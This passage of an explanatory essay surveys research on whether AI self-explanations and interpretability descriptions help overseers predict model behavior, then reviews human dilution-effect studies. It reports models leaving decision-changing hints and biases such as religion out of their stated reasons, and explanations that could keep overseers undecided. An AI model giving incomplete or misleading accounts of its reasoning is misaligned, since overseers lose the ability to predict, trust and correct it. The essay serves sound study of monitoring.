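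Whether an overseer sees the hint acknowledged also depends on which text they read. In a rough keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers.

These tests provide only half of what we need for prediction because they cover only cases where the hint changed the answer. A model might mention the professor in 75% of those cases and also in 75% of the cases where the hint made no difference. The mention would then have a likelihood ratio of one, so we could not use it to judge whether the hint mattered. A predictor who can see the hint in the prompt can use a base rate, since Young's models switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues expect hint tests to become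 less useful as newer models stop being swayed by hints, but the open models of early 2026 were still switching to hinted answers at these rates.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint may only be incomplete, since it compresses a very large computation into a few sentences and has to leave something out. They had small models answer the same hinted question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it came close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. With hints hidden in formatting or metadata, sampling more chains hardly raised this chance. They also found that chains that never mention the hint can still carry part of its influence on the answer.

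This is a fair reply to the charge that chains of thought are merely decorative. But it doesn't help a predictor who reads only one chain, because a factor the model omitted for brevity is just as missing as one it concealed. Reading several chains might help, at least with the kinds of influence that models sometimes mention.

### Omissions that nobody planted

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models for factors that influenced their decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions but were missing from their explanations. A language model proposed factors that might matter, then wrote pairs of applications that differed in one factor. The researchers flagged a factor if it shifted the tested model's decisions and that model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. They found unmentioned effects of gender,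 race and religion, and of less obvious factors such as an applicant's Spanish skills or the formality of their writing.

Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion. It cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In two applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

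An omission like this matters for fairness, but it makes predictions only slightly worse, because a net shift of 3.7 approvals in 100 would seldom change anyone's best guess about a single application. An explanation that leaves out something we very much want to know can therefore be nearly as useful for forecasting as a complete one.

### Reasons that any reader would have supplied

The debt-to-income ratio is a reason any loan officer would expect, and the model gave it for both decisions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* has a similar case. Someone asks GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 answers yes and correctly explains that a BLT contains bacon and that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. Someone then asks whether it is hard to find pork belly there, and GPT-4 answers no.

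A reader who knows anything about Morocco would probably have predicted "yes" to the second question without the explanation. As with the calculus lesson, the facts were true but already familiar, and they didn't show when GPT-4 would apply them. Generic content is harder to notice than omission because each statement is relevant and correct.

### Explanations that give the answer away

Some explanations give the predictor new information only by restating the answer that the predictor has to name. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* estimates that human-written explanations revealed the answer about 85% of the time for a set of commonsense questions and 97% of the time for a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

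The correction works in three steps. A predictor (here a small language model) first tries to name the system's answer from the explanation alone, without the question. If it succeeds, the explanation counts as leaking. Next, the researchers calculate the simulatability gain separately for the leaking and the non-leaking explanations, using the question alone as the baseline. Finally, they average the two gains with equal weight:

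Adjusted score = ½ × (gain among leaking explanations) + ½ × (gain among non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 20 points, while the other 20 lower it by 10. The unadjusted gain is 14 points, but the adjusted score is only 5.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On the commonsense questions, one system's explanations let the predictor name 92.3% of its answers, compared with 90.1% for human-written explanations. After adjustment, the system's explanations scored −1.3 and the human-written ones scored 14.7. However, the adjustment gives leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight as groups, so where 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half the score. The leakage test is also crude, because a predictor choosing among three options will sometimes guess correctly.

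Most of the newer experiments test predictions about a different input, which largely avoids the problem. The information condition then applies to an answer that the explanation could not simply have restated, as long as the system wrote the explanation before seeing the new question.

### Whether plausible explanations predict better

The evidence suggests that people can't tell informative explanations from empty ones by reading them. In the leakage study, crowd workers rated explanations on a five-point scale, and their ratings did not track the adjusted scores. Explanations that gave the answer away were rated higher than those that didn't, at 2.58 against 2.44 on one set of questions and 3.21 against 3.02 on the other.

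*Do Models Explain Themselves?* tested this more directly. For each question, the researchers collected two explanations from GPT-3.5 and two from GPT-4. They measured precision, the share of the model's follow-up answers that a reader correctly inferred from the explanation, leaving out follow-ups that the explanation had no bearing on. Other people rated each explanation's plausibility, meaning how factual and coherent it was. Among explanations of the same question, plausibility and precision were almost uncorrelated (0.012, or 0.021 by rank).

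Raters often disagreed about plausibility, but their ratings still correlated at 0.388, so noise in the ratings can't explain why the correlation between plausibility and precision was so close to zero. The precision scores were also noisy, because each explanation on the yes-or-no questions had ten follow-ups and only about six were usable. That noise could hide a modest relationship but is unlikely to hide a strong one. The researchers reasonably conclude that training models to write explanations people like may not make the models easier to predict.

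### Descriptions of internal parts

Descriptions of a network's components need not depend on what the model writes about itself, so they could in principle supply what a self-explanation omits. The usual way to score these descriptions comes from a method OpenAI released in 2023. A language model reads passages on which a neuron is very active and describes what they have in common. A second model gets only the description and predicts how active the neuron will be on each word of some passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) applies the same idea to image networks, with 10,000 unseen inputs.

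This is a simulatability test for a single neuron, and like the others it needs a no-explanation baseline. Xupeng Chen's *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) provides one for a popular variant, in which a language model sees passages with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the description. In records from Neuronpedia, a public library of such descriptions, passages had an average of 3.6 marks when the component was inactive and 1.9 when it was active. A rule that used only the number of marks reached 96.9% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of passage, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the description.

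The counting rule had an advantage because Chen supplied the number of marks in the inactive passages. A similar rule without that information still scored 90.2% on 500 new components, compared with 84.4% for the language models. A high score on this test is therefore poor evidence for the description, though these results don't show that the language models were counting marks or that published rankings of descriptions are wrong.

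The descriptions still had some predictive value on passages without these cues. Predictions from the real descriptions had an average correlation of 0.331 with actual activity, compared with 0.013 for predictions from shuffled descriptions. The higher correlation accounts for about 11% of the variation.

Even from a perfect score, we would learn only when a component is active. *Circuit Insights* (2025) separates such scores from tests of whether a description captures the component's effect on what the model writes. An overseer needs the second kind of test. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used realistic cases to test for effects on what a model writes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function and gave the wrong range for its output in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it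 made the mistake in 1 of 30.

The researchers took claims from thousands of such experiments, each saying that a particular edit would change a particular behavior. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original exchange and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could also use one of three tools that put the network's internal activity into words. None of the tools improved its forecasts or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

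The tools' output almost always described both the feature that the edit changed and the behavior. But when the researchers checked one tool's output for statements that the feature caused the behavior, they found them for only 0.6% of the true claims. This is the same omission problem at the level of the network. The output improved some forecasts, but it misled the predictor about as much.

Earlier studies found that similar tools do help uncover odd behavior that researchers deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves an easily spotted foreign concept in the network's activity, while the cause of an ordinary mistake is in the prompt. They studied only behaviors whose cause a prompt edit could isolate. The tools may do better on other behaviors, but nobody has a way to check the answers there.

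### What a model may know about itself

The best argument that self-explanations can meet the information condition is that a model has access to its own internal states and an outsider doesn't. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this the privileged access hypothesis. Felix Binder and colleagues tested it in *Looking Inward* (2024). According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), a model trained to predict its own behavior predicted it better than a second model with the same information about it. If both models had the same information, the first model's advantage must have come from something else.

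*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another possible reading, which is that models predict similar models best, and each model is most similar to itself. On this reading, a model that predicts its own behavior well has no special access to its own workings and simply responds to the question as it would have anyway. A predictor could still use the resulting forecast, but producing it is closer to running the system again than to explaining it.

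Later tests mostly provided evidence against privileged access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test in which a model writes a sentence and then judges whether its "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, was high or low. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. Singh and colleagues reexamined experiments in which models seemed to report on their own internal activity, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did as well or better. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to forecast how edits would change their own behavior and each other's. Each model forecast the other's behavior as well as the other forecast its own.

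However, a system's own explanations had a small but consistent advantage in the swap test. Singh and colleagues also describe a cleaner positive result from Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models could then report those weights accurately. Nobody could have guessed random weights from common sense, so the reports contained information that a generic explanation would lack. The models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves instead of observing their own computation, but a predictor could use the weights either way.

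## When more information does not improve accuracy

In the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, models accurately reported the weights behind their choices. To predict a choice from such a report, a reader has to multiply each weight by the value of the matching feature, add up the products for each option and compare the totals. Most people could do this for two features, but with eight, or with the same facts spread over several paragraphs, a reader could have all the necessary information and still predict no better than before.

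Around 1973 the psychologist Paul Slovic studied a similar problem with eight experienced handicappers, who predict horse races from charts of past performance. The Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter from a CIA book on intelligence analysis, describes the procedure. Each handicapper looked at 88 variables, such as the jockey's record and the weight the horse would carry, and picked the five he would want if limited to five, then his best 10, 20 and 40. Slovic gave him these data for 40 past races, disguised so that he could not recognize the races. The handicapper predicted the first five finishers in each race four times, once each with 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables.

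Collins reports in *Additional information* that the eight handicappers picked the winner 17% of the time on average, whether they had five, ten or 40 items of information per horse. Guessing would have scored 10%, since each race had ten horses. The accuracy they expected rose from 19% with five items to 24% with ten and more than 30% with 40. Individually, three handicappers became less accurate with more information, two improved and three stayed about the same.

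The eight handicappers each predicted 40 races, for a total of 320 predictions at each level of information. With that many predictions, chance would typically shift each accuracy figure by about two percentage points, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. Each handicapper also got his five favorite items first, so the other 35 may have added little.

Slovic also had the handicappers judge races a second time. They often changed their rankings, and changed them more when they had more information, according to an extract from Slovic's talk reproduced in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020). In the lens model's terms, their consistency fell, which on its own should have made them less accurate. Their accuracy held steady, so the extra items may have contributed something useful that the inconsistency canceled out. In the talk itself, *Behavioral problems of adhering to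 a decision policy*, Slovic (1973) says that random error and systematic bias pull people away from the rules they mean to follow, often without their noticing.

### A few cues at a time

People tend to use fewer cues than they think. In one experiment described by the Center for the Study of Intelligence, stock market analysts predicted the long-term price gains of 50 securities and then explained how much weight they had given to each kind of data. A statistical model fitted to their predictions described their actual weighting more accurately than their explanations did. At least eight studies in different fields have used this method and likewise found that experts overestimated the influence of minor factors and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones.

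The chapter quotes one speculative explanation, that we remember considering each factor at some point but don't notice that we rarely consider more than one or two at once. This could also explain the handicappers' inconsistency. Someone who can attend to only two or three items can pick from many more combinations when there are 40 items than when there are five, and may pick a different one the next time.

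People also make up their minds on less evidence than they expect to need. In *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, Klein and O'Brien (2018) showed participants a series of similar paintings. Some participants predicted how many they would need to see before deciding whether they liked the style, and others viewed the paintings one by one until they decided. On average, the first group predicted 16.3 paintings, and the second group decided after 3.5. Deciding early saved no time, because the second group had to view all 40 paintings either way. It also did no harm, because nobody can be wrong about which paintings they like. But a person who reads a long explanation of an AI system may also form an expectation from the first few lines, and the lines that matter for the next case may come later.

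College football experts did slightly better with extra information than the handicappers did. In one of three studies in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008), they predicted the winners of games between unnamed teams, starting with six performance measures for each team and receiving six more at a time. According to The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), the experts were right about 63% of the time and 68% confident with six measures. Another 24 measures raised their accuracy by about four points, to 67%, and their confidence by eleven, to 79%. Tsai and colleagues conclude that people don't allow for their own limited ability to use additional information.

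Even a single familiar fact can make predictions worse, without any overload. Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, asked people to predict the results of professional basketball games from the teams' win records and the halftime score. Half of the participants also learned the teams' names. The names made basketball fans more confident, but participants who knew them relied less on the statistics, partly because they favored familiar teams, and so their predictions were less accurate. Fans who bet real money earned less when they knew the names, but still believed the names had helped.

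Three items are few enough to keep in mind, so people must have used the names in place of better evidence. A self-explanation could have the same effect if it mentions a familiar reason, such as an applicant's debt, and the reader then focuses less on how often the system approves such applications.

### A model with its formula on display

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested these limits with a model that predicted apartment prices in one New York neighborhood. All participants saw the same predicted prices and the same eight facts about each apartment, including its size, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. Only the description of the model differed. It showed the model using either all eight facts or just size and bathrooms, with its weights either visible or hidden. After ten practice apartments,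 participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new ones, then saw its prediction and estimated the real price.

The visible weights were a perfectly faithful explanation because they were the model itself, so anyone who did the arithmetic could have predicted its answers almost exactly.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. People who saw all eight weights did worst, with larger errors on average than people who saw no weights. A second experiment, with 750 new people and lower prices, had the same result. The researchers had not planned to examine the eight-weight group separately, and they compared it with the other three groups combined, so these results don't establish that seeing eight weights is worse than seeing none. But the short formula clearly helped people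 who had already seen ten examples, and there is no sign that the complete one did.

Predicting the model better did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, participants would on average have estimated the real price more accurately by copying the model's price than by adjusting it. Those who saw the two-feature formula departed from the model's price as much as those who were told only that the model used eight features.

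The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. In both experiments, people who could see the model's weights, including the one that caused the mistake, corrected this price less than people who could not. For an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups departed from the model's price by similar amounts, perhaps because that layout is less odd.

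Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people focused so much on the weights that they missed the strange layout, and two further experiments support this. In one, people estimated all the prices themselves before learning anything about the model. Those who were then shown the weights were better at correcting the model's mistakes than people shown the weights in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants saw a note saying that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

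Lack of attention seems a better explanation than greater trust in a formula people can see. Participants with the two-feature formula were only slightly more confident in the model than those with the hidden eight-feature one in the first experiment, and not detectably more confident in the second. The participants were online workers, and people who read formulas for a living might be less distracted by the weights.

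### How readers use feature scores

Feature attributions remove some of this work, because the method has already combined each weight with the value of its feature. To study how readers use the resulting scores, *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while guessing how a model would classify cases with five attributes, such as wines described by their alcohol, acidity and three other properties. Some explanations used bars to show only how important each attribute was, while others also showed which of the two answers it favored.

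When the bars showed a direction, all the students added them up, often looking only at the longest ones. Bars without a direction led to a greater variety of strategies:

- Some students looked at the attributes with the longest bars and tried to remember an earlier case with similar values.
- Others worked out from memory which answer each attribute favored, and then added up the bars.
- A few looked for patterns in the bars alone, for instance by choosing one answer whenever acidity mattered more than alcohol. This works poorly because the importance of an attribute depends on its value.
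- Some ignored the bars and relied on one or two attributes that had seemed to matter in earlier cases, as students without explanations did.

One student who ended up ignoring the bars had used them a lot at first, but lost faith in them after some wrong guesses.

The researchers then tested 335 people online and inferred each person's strategy by finding the simulated strategy that best matched their answers. When the bars showed no direction, 22% to 35% of sessions, depending on the dataset, best matched the strategy of ignoring the bars. Adding up the bars gave the most accurate predictions. About 14% of participants best matched random guessing. These shares are rough because each match is based on 18 choices between two answers, and the true strategy may not have been among the candidates.

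Bars with a direction nearly give away the answer, because they explain the prediction that the reader is trying to guess. Cases without bars are a fairer test. On those, people who had practiced with either kind of bar generally did better than people who had never seen any, although which differences were significant varied between datasets. They had learned something about the model that people did not learn from ten practice cases alone. But only 32% to 65% of the people who had practiced with directional bars were still adding up remembered scores once the bars were gone, and the rest had gone back to relying on a few attributes.

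Rawshan and colleagues also simulated readers who saw up to nine attributes, and found that directional bars stayed useful as attributes were added. But the simulated readers add up nine bars as reliably as three, so the result isn't evidence against overload in human readers.

### When added information does help

More information sometimes improves accuracy. In *The Effects of Amount of Information Provided and Feedback of Results*, Hammer and Ringel gave 60 people a series of decision tasks and found that accuracy and confidence rose with the amount of information. For 40% of their correct answers, people thought they had too little information to act on.

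The content of new information probably matters more than its amount. The Center for the Study of Intelligence argues that accuracy improves little when analysts get more detail about factors they already consider, or information about factors that play no real part in their judgment. Correcting the figure for a key factor can help. Better understanding how the factors work together can also help, and it helped people learn in the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected. An explanation of an AI system should provide this kind of understanding.

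The reader also needs the information in a usable form. Hong and Roth's quoted sentences helped a language model much more than single words did, perhaps because a whole sentence states a fact that the predictor can apply to the next question.

*Less is more* (Kleinberg and Marsh, 2023) found something similar with people. Participants answered questions about everyday decisions, such as how a particular person could best manage their weight. Some saw a large diagram of causes and effects, some saw only the part relevant to the question, and some saw no diagram. Those with the small diagram made the best decisions. Highlighting the relevant path in the large diagram also helped, much as the note about unusual apartments did. But adding even a little information beyond what the question required made the small diagram less useful. In earlier work, Kleinberg and Marsh had found that fairly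 simple diagrams covering more than one question made decisions about familiar topics worse than no diagram did.

Kleinberg and Marsh knew the question when they drew each of the small diagrams, and they included only the causes that led to the answer they counted as correct. People who explain an AI system's past answer usually don't know which case the reader will have to predict next, so they can't leave out everything that will turn out not to matter. Letting readers choose how much to see may not solve this. When Kleinberg and Marsh gave people that choice, those who asked for the most complex diagram made worse decisions, and so did those who thought they needed no diagram.

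## How irrelevant detail weakens good evidence

Even when a reader finds the one useful line in an explanation, the irrelevant details around it can lead them to give it too little weight, so they revise their forecast too little.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model rejects half of a certain kind of loan application. Its explanation of an earlier decision mentions debt, and such mentions are four times as common when the model goes on to reject the next application as when it approves it. The explanation also mentions the applicant's job, home town and reason for borrowing, which are equally common in both situations. The likelihood ratio is 4 for the debt and one for each of the other details, so the odds of rejection are:

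1 × 4 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 4, which is a probability of 80%

A reader who averages the four items instead treats them like four opinions, one for 80% and three for 50%:

(80 + 50 + 50 + 50) ÷ 4 = 57.5%

If the model rejects 80% of these applications, forecasting 57.5% instead of 80% raises the average Brier penalty from 0.160 to 0.211. But both forecasts favor rejection, so a test that only counts right and wrong guesses would score them the same.

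The harm does show up in such a test when the evidence has to overcome a base rate. If a model changes its answer on 20% of follow-up questions, a clue with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises the chance of a change to 67%. If the reader averages that with three irrelevant details, each of which leaves the chance at 20%, the estimate falls to 32% and the reader goes back to predicting "no change". Psychologists call this weakening the dilution effect.

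### Three or 31 hours of study

In 1981, Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley described how irrelevant detail weakens the effect of useful evidence on people's predictions. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) summarizes one of their results. People made confident predictions about a student's grades when they knew only how many hours he studied each week, such as 3 or 31. Their predictions became more moderate, sometimes dramatically, when they also learned something useless, such as how many plants he kept.

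Tetlock and Boettger then ran their own version with 160 undergraduates, who predicted the grade average of a student called Robert. Some read not only how many hours he studied but also that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, or that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. At least 80% of a separate group had rated each of these additional facts as worthless for predicting grades. The instructions were to predict the university's average, about 3.0, if nothing in the description seemed useful. Half of the participants expected to discuss their impressions in a recorded interview afterward.

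The table shows how far the average prediction was from 3.0, in grade points:

| What people read besides the hours | No interview expected | Interview expected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| More evidence for the same conclusion | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Evidence for the opposite conclusion | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Among people who expected an interview, irrelevant facts made predictions less extreme almost as much as real evidence for the opposite conclusion did. These people made more extreme predictions than other participants when all the evidence pointed one way, so general caution doesn't explain the effect. They seem to have tried harder to find meaning in whatever information they had. One took the two-month relationship as a sign of emotional instability, and another took Robert's cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality. The results were much the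 same in a second task, about whether a therapy patient was likely to be a child abuser. People who must justify their forecasts about an AI system may read its explanations the same way.

Robert was fictional, so this experiment can't show whether the irrelevant facts made people's predictions less accurate. If study time predicts grades only weakly, people who knew only his study time made predictions that were too extreme, and adding the detail about tennis may have made predictions more accurate.

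A 1975 experiment by Shanteau avoids this problem because its question had a correct answer. Participants knew that one box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and that another held the reverse. The experimenter drew beads from one of the boxes, putting each one back, and participants estimated the probability that it was the mostly white box. The first two beads were white, which makes the probability 84%. Each of the next two pairs was one white and one red, which is equally likely from either box, so the probability stayed at 84%. The average estimate was 69.3% after the first pair, 64.0% after the second and 60.6% after the third. The estimates were too low from the start, and they fell further after each uninformative pair.

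In 2013 Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanial Peterson found that an unstructured interview made people's predictions of real students' grades less accurate. Their study goes further than Sarbin's study of college counselors because it measures the effect of the interview itself. An interview can weaken the influence of better evidence, but it can also leave a false impression that pushes the prediction in the wrong direction, and the study doesn't cleanly separate the two effects.

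### Averaging, similarity or conversation

If people average evidence when they should multiply likelihood ratios, any neutral item will dilute a forecast, whatever its content. This account fits the bead results better than it fits descriptions of people, where the content of the irrelevant details matters. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, found that the result depended on how typical the details were of the person's category.

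Their finding supports a refined version of Nisbett and colleagues' original explanation, that people judge by similarity. A student who studies three hours a week closely resembles our picture of someone with poor grades. If we learn that he also owns a tennis racket and some house plants, he resembles that picture less, although his grades are no more likely to be good. On this account, a detail that fits the picture should leave the forecast unchanged or even strengthen it.

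Similarity doesn't easily explain the bead results, however. After six draws, the sample was 67% white, much closer to the 70% in the mostly white box than the first two draws had been. If people were judging by similarity, they should have become more confident, but they became less confident.

Another explanation is based on ordinary conversation. We usually assume that people tell us things for a reason, so participants may conclude that an experimenter who mentions tennis thinks it matters. In *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, Igou and Bless (2005) gave people favorable or unfavorable information about a product, with or without irrelevant additions. They warned half of the participants beforehand that some of the information might not be relevant. The usual dilution effect disappeared among participants who had been warned.

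Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, disputed this. A reanalysis of the same data gave the conversational account weak support at best, and a new experiment with 224 people gave it none. In that experiment, only people with a strong personal need for structure showed the dilution effect. A meta-analysis also found that dilution occurred whether or not conversational norms applied. Igou defended the original result in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007) and pointed to limits in Kemmelmeier's explanation.

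Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to keep participants from treating the experimenter as the source of the information. They had 185 people read a summary of a Paris court case and estimate the probability that the defendant had committed assault. Participants then learned that he had repeatedly threatened the victim, and some also learned that he walked with long strides and wore bright clothes. When the information had no named source, the threats alone raised the estimate by 9.3 points, while the threats with the irrelevant details raised it by 4.8. When witnesses supplied the information, the threats alone raised the estimate by 7.4 points, while the threats with the irrelevant details lowered it by 1.4.

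So dilution can occur when the irrelevant remark comes from a witness. This weakens the conversational account but doesn't rule it out, since a juror may assume that a court hears a witness for a reason. The witness who described the clothes was also unreliable, which may have cast doubt on the whole case. In a second study, 100 people estimated how a jury would react. An unreliable witness's irrelevant testimony lowered their estimates from 71.6% to 63.8%, while a reliable witness's made no clear difference. But when the irrelevant witness was reliable, an unreliable witness had described the threats. That testimony had already lowered the estimates, leaving little for the irrelevant testimony to dilute.

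A gap between two forecasts also doesn't show which is wrong. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* addresses this by asking people to judge likelihood ratios for simple perceptual displays, so that each judgment has a correct value. As the title indicates, it attributes the error to people's inferences rather than to how they combine evidence.

No single account explains all of these results, and different tasks may well produce dilution in different ways. The conversational account seems especially relevant to explanations of AI systems. Someone given a list of factors behind a decision has more or less been told that those factors mattered, which is a much stronger hint than an experimenter's stray remark about tennis. If the list includes factors that had no influence on the decision, the reader will reasonably assume they mattered and make a worse prediction as a result.

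### Resetting to exactly 50%

In most of these studies, whether a detail was irrelevant was a matter of opinion. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) defined irrelevance mathematically and explained this to participants. The 379 people in their experiment at the University of Siena had to work out which of two possibilities was true. In each of ten rounds, they received a signal that had a 0.45 probability of pointing to the true possibility, a 0.30 probability of pointing to the false one, and a 0.25 probability of being uninformative. Participants knew these figures. After every signal they stated a probability, and earned more the closer it was to the truth.

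One group read a story about thefts in a small town with two suspects. Informative clues named a suspect, while uninformative clues only described the investigation. Similarly, in the opening scenario, an artist's sketches of the two suspects looked too much alike to help. A second group had the same problem with colored balls drawn from one of two urns, where white balls were uninformative. A third group read the theft story, but in the uninformative rounds they saw a message that there was no new information.

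A clue that points to a suspect has a likelihood ratio of 0.45 ÷ 0.30, or 1.5. Someone who has seen three more clues against one suspect than against the other should put the probability of that suspect's guilt at 77%. An uninformative clue should leave that answer unchanged, but after seeing one, many people said exactly 50%.

| | Story with irrelevant clues | Urn | Story with "no information" messages |
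|---|---|---|---|
| Belief changed after an uninformative signal | 76.3% of cases | 63.6% | 61.7% |
| Average change | 14.2 points | 10.3 | 5.1 |
| People best described as resetting to 50% | 36.7% | 21.6% | 8.9% |
| People best described as leaving their belief alone | 46.9% | 65.5% | 83.0% |

The remaining participants best fitted cruder rules, which jump to certainty after every informative signal.

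Forgetting can't explain the resets, because participants saw a reminder of all their earlier signals in every round. People also seemed to update from the reset belief rather than correct it. When an informative clue followed a reset in the theft story, the next answer was on average about 4 points from what Bayes' rule gives for someone starting at 50%, and about 19 points from the result for someone returning to their earlier belief.

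The difference between the two versions of the story is the firmest result. The evidence for a difference between the story and the urn is weaker. The resetting rule fit more people in the story group, but when Albertazzi and colleagues compared how often people reset at equal levels of accumulated evidence, they found no statistically significant differences between the story and the urn.

It isn't clear why people chose exactly 50%. Random error would have scattered their answers. An answer of 50% paid the same whichever suspect was guilty, so it was a safe choice for anyone the new clue had left unsure how to read the old ones. The researchers consider this explanation plausible but did not measure it.

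Resetting also changes how we should read the older experiments. If 37% of people discard the evidence and drop from 80% to 50%, while everyone else handles it correctly and stays at 80%, the average falls to 69%. Average estimates alone, such as those for the beads, can't distinguish this from everyone partly averaging the evidence.

Resets do more damage when evidence builds up slowly. In simulations based on the observed reset rates, a person needed a median of 74 signals to become 95% sure with irrelevant story clues, 42 with "no information" messages, and 40 with perfect updating. To become 80% sure, the medians were 17, 14 and 14. The larger figures assume that people would keep resetting at the same rates for dozens of rounds, although the rates were measured over only ten rounds. Albertazzi and colleagues point out that someone could use true but irrelevant details to keep an audience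 undecided without lying. An AI system's explanation could have the same effect on an overseer, whether or not the effect is intended.

Not every experiment of this kind finds dilution. Albertazzi and colleagues report that a 1977 study by Troutman and Shanteau found that neutral samples moved people's estimates toward 50%, but LaBella and Koehler failed to replicate this in 2004. When people revised their estimates step by step, they largely ignored neutral evidence. The urn results from Siena are consistent with this mixed record, because about two thirds of participants fitted a rule that ignores neutral signals. Dilution occurs in some settings, but an irrelevant detail won't necessarily change a forecaster's estimate.

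### Language models and irrelevant text

A language model that predicts another system's behavior reads the same explanations a person would. Several experiments from 2026 provide evidence on whether irrelevant text affects the model's judgment, though they measure different things.

In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models that classify users' requests as safe or unsafe. Some requests used slang or mentioned events after July 2024, and the researchers supplied a note explaining the unfamiliar term. These notes improved the models' performance by about 10% on average. Attaching notes from other requests did not noticeably reduce performance.

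The judges may have resisted irrelevant detail because they rarely change their verdicts, rather than because they weigh evidence well. When the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe", the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on one set of requests, although more than 15% should have changed under the new definitions. The judges that most often changed their verdicts after reading a relevant note also tended to change them after reading an irrelevant one. A predictor that resists irrelevant detail because it rarely revises its first opinion wouldn't gain much from a good explanation either.

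Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, found that irrelevant text generally lowered language models' accuracy on 100 multiple-choice law questions. They put 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery on either side of each question, or scattered such sentences through it. They tested only three small OpenAI models, all far behind the current ones, and draw no firm conclusions from such a small sample. The models may also have had trouble locating the question among the added sentences, which is a different problem from finding the evidence and giving it too little weight.

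The closest result to dilution comes from medicine. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) examines whether models can tell when a case contains enough information to settle a question. Adding irrelevant text made all five models more inclined to treat a case as undecidable when they answered without reasoning first, although the correct answer had not changed. Like the people in Siena, the models acted as if the extra text made the existing evidence less conclusive. Letting them reason first greatly reduced the effect but did not always remove it, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed some of it. Reasoning apparently helped the models discard irrelevant text, whereas Tetlock and Boettger's more thoughtful participants tried to use irrelevant details.

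### Dilution by explanations of AI systems

Researchers do not seem to have tested dilution directly with explanations of AI systems. The prediction experiments with people and language models compared having an explanation with not having one, but a test of dilution would keep the useful part of an explanation fixed and vary only the irrelevant part. Some of Hong and Roth's volunteers switched to wrong answers after reading a plausible detail, which is a similar effect, but persuading someone of a wrong answer is different from diluting the evidence for the right one.

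Most of those experiments also counted only right and wrong guesses, which would have hidden much of the effect. Mills and colleagues collected probabilities, so their data could show whether GPT-4's forecasts moved toward 50%, or toward the model's average answer, when it read explanations alongside the ten examples. They found that adding explanations left the average error roughly unchanged. This could be because such a shift offset the benefit of some real information in the explanations, or because the explanations contained no information.

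A direct test would be easier with an AI system than with a student like Robert. Robert's irrelevant traits had to be chosen by asking people what they thought was irrelevant, whereas researchers can measure which details affect a system's answers. They could then write an explanation that includes one factor with a known likelihood ratio, add true sentences about details that don't affect the system's answers, and ask predictors for probabilities. For some predictors, they could label these details as having no effect on the answer. If explanations work like the theft story, the label should restore most of the lost accuracy.

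## How explanations raise confidence without raising accuracy

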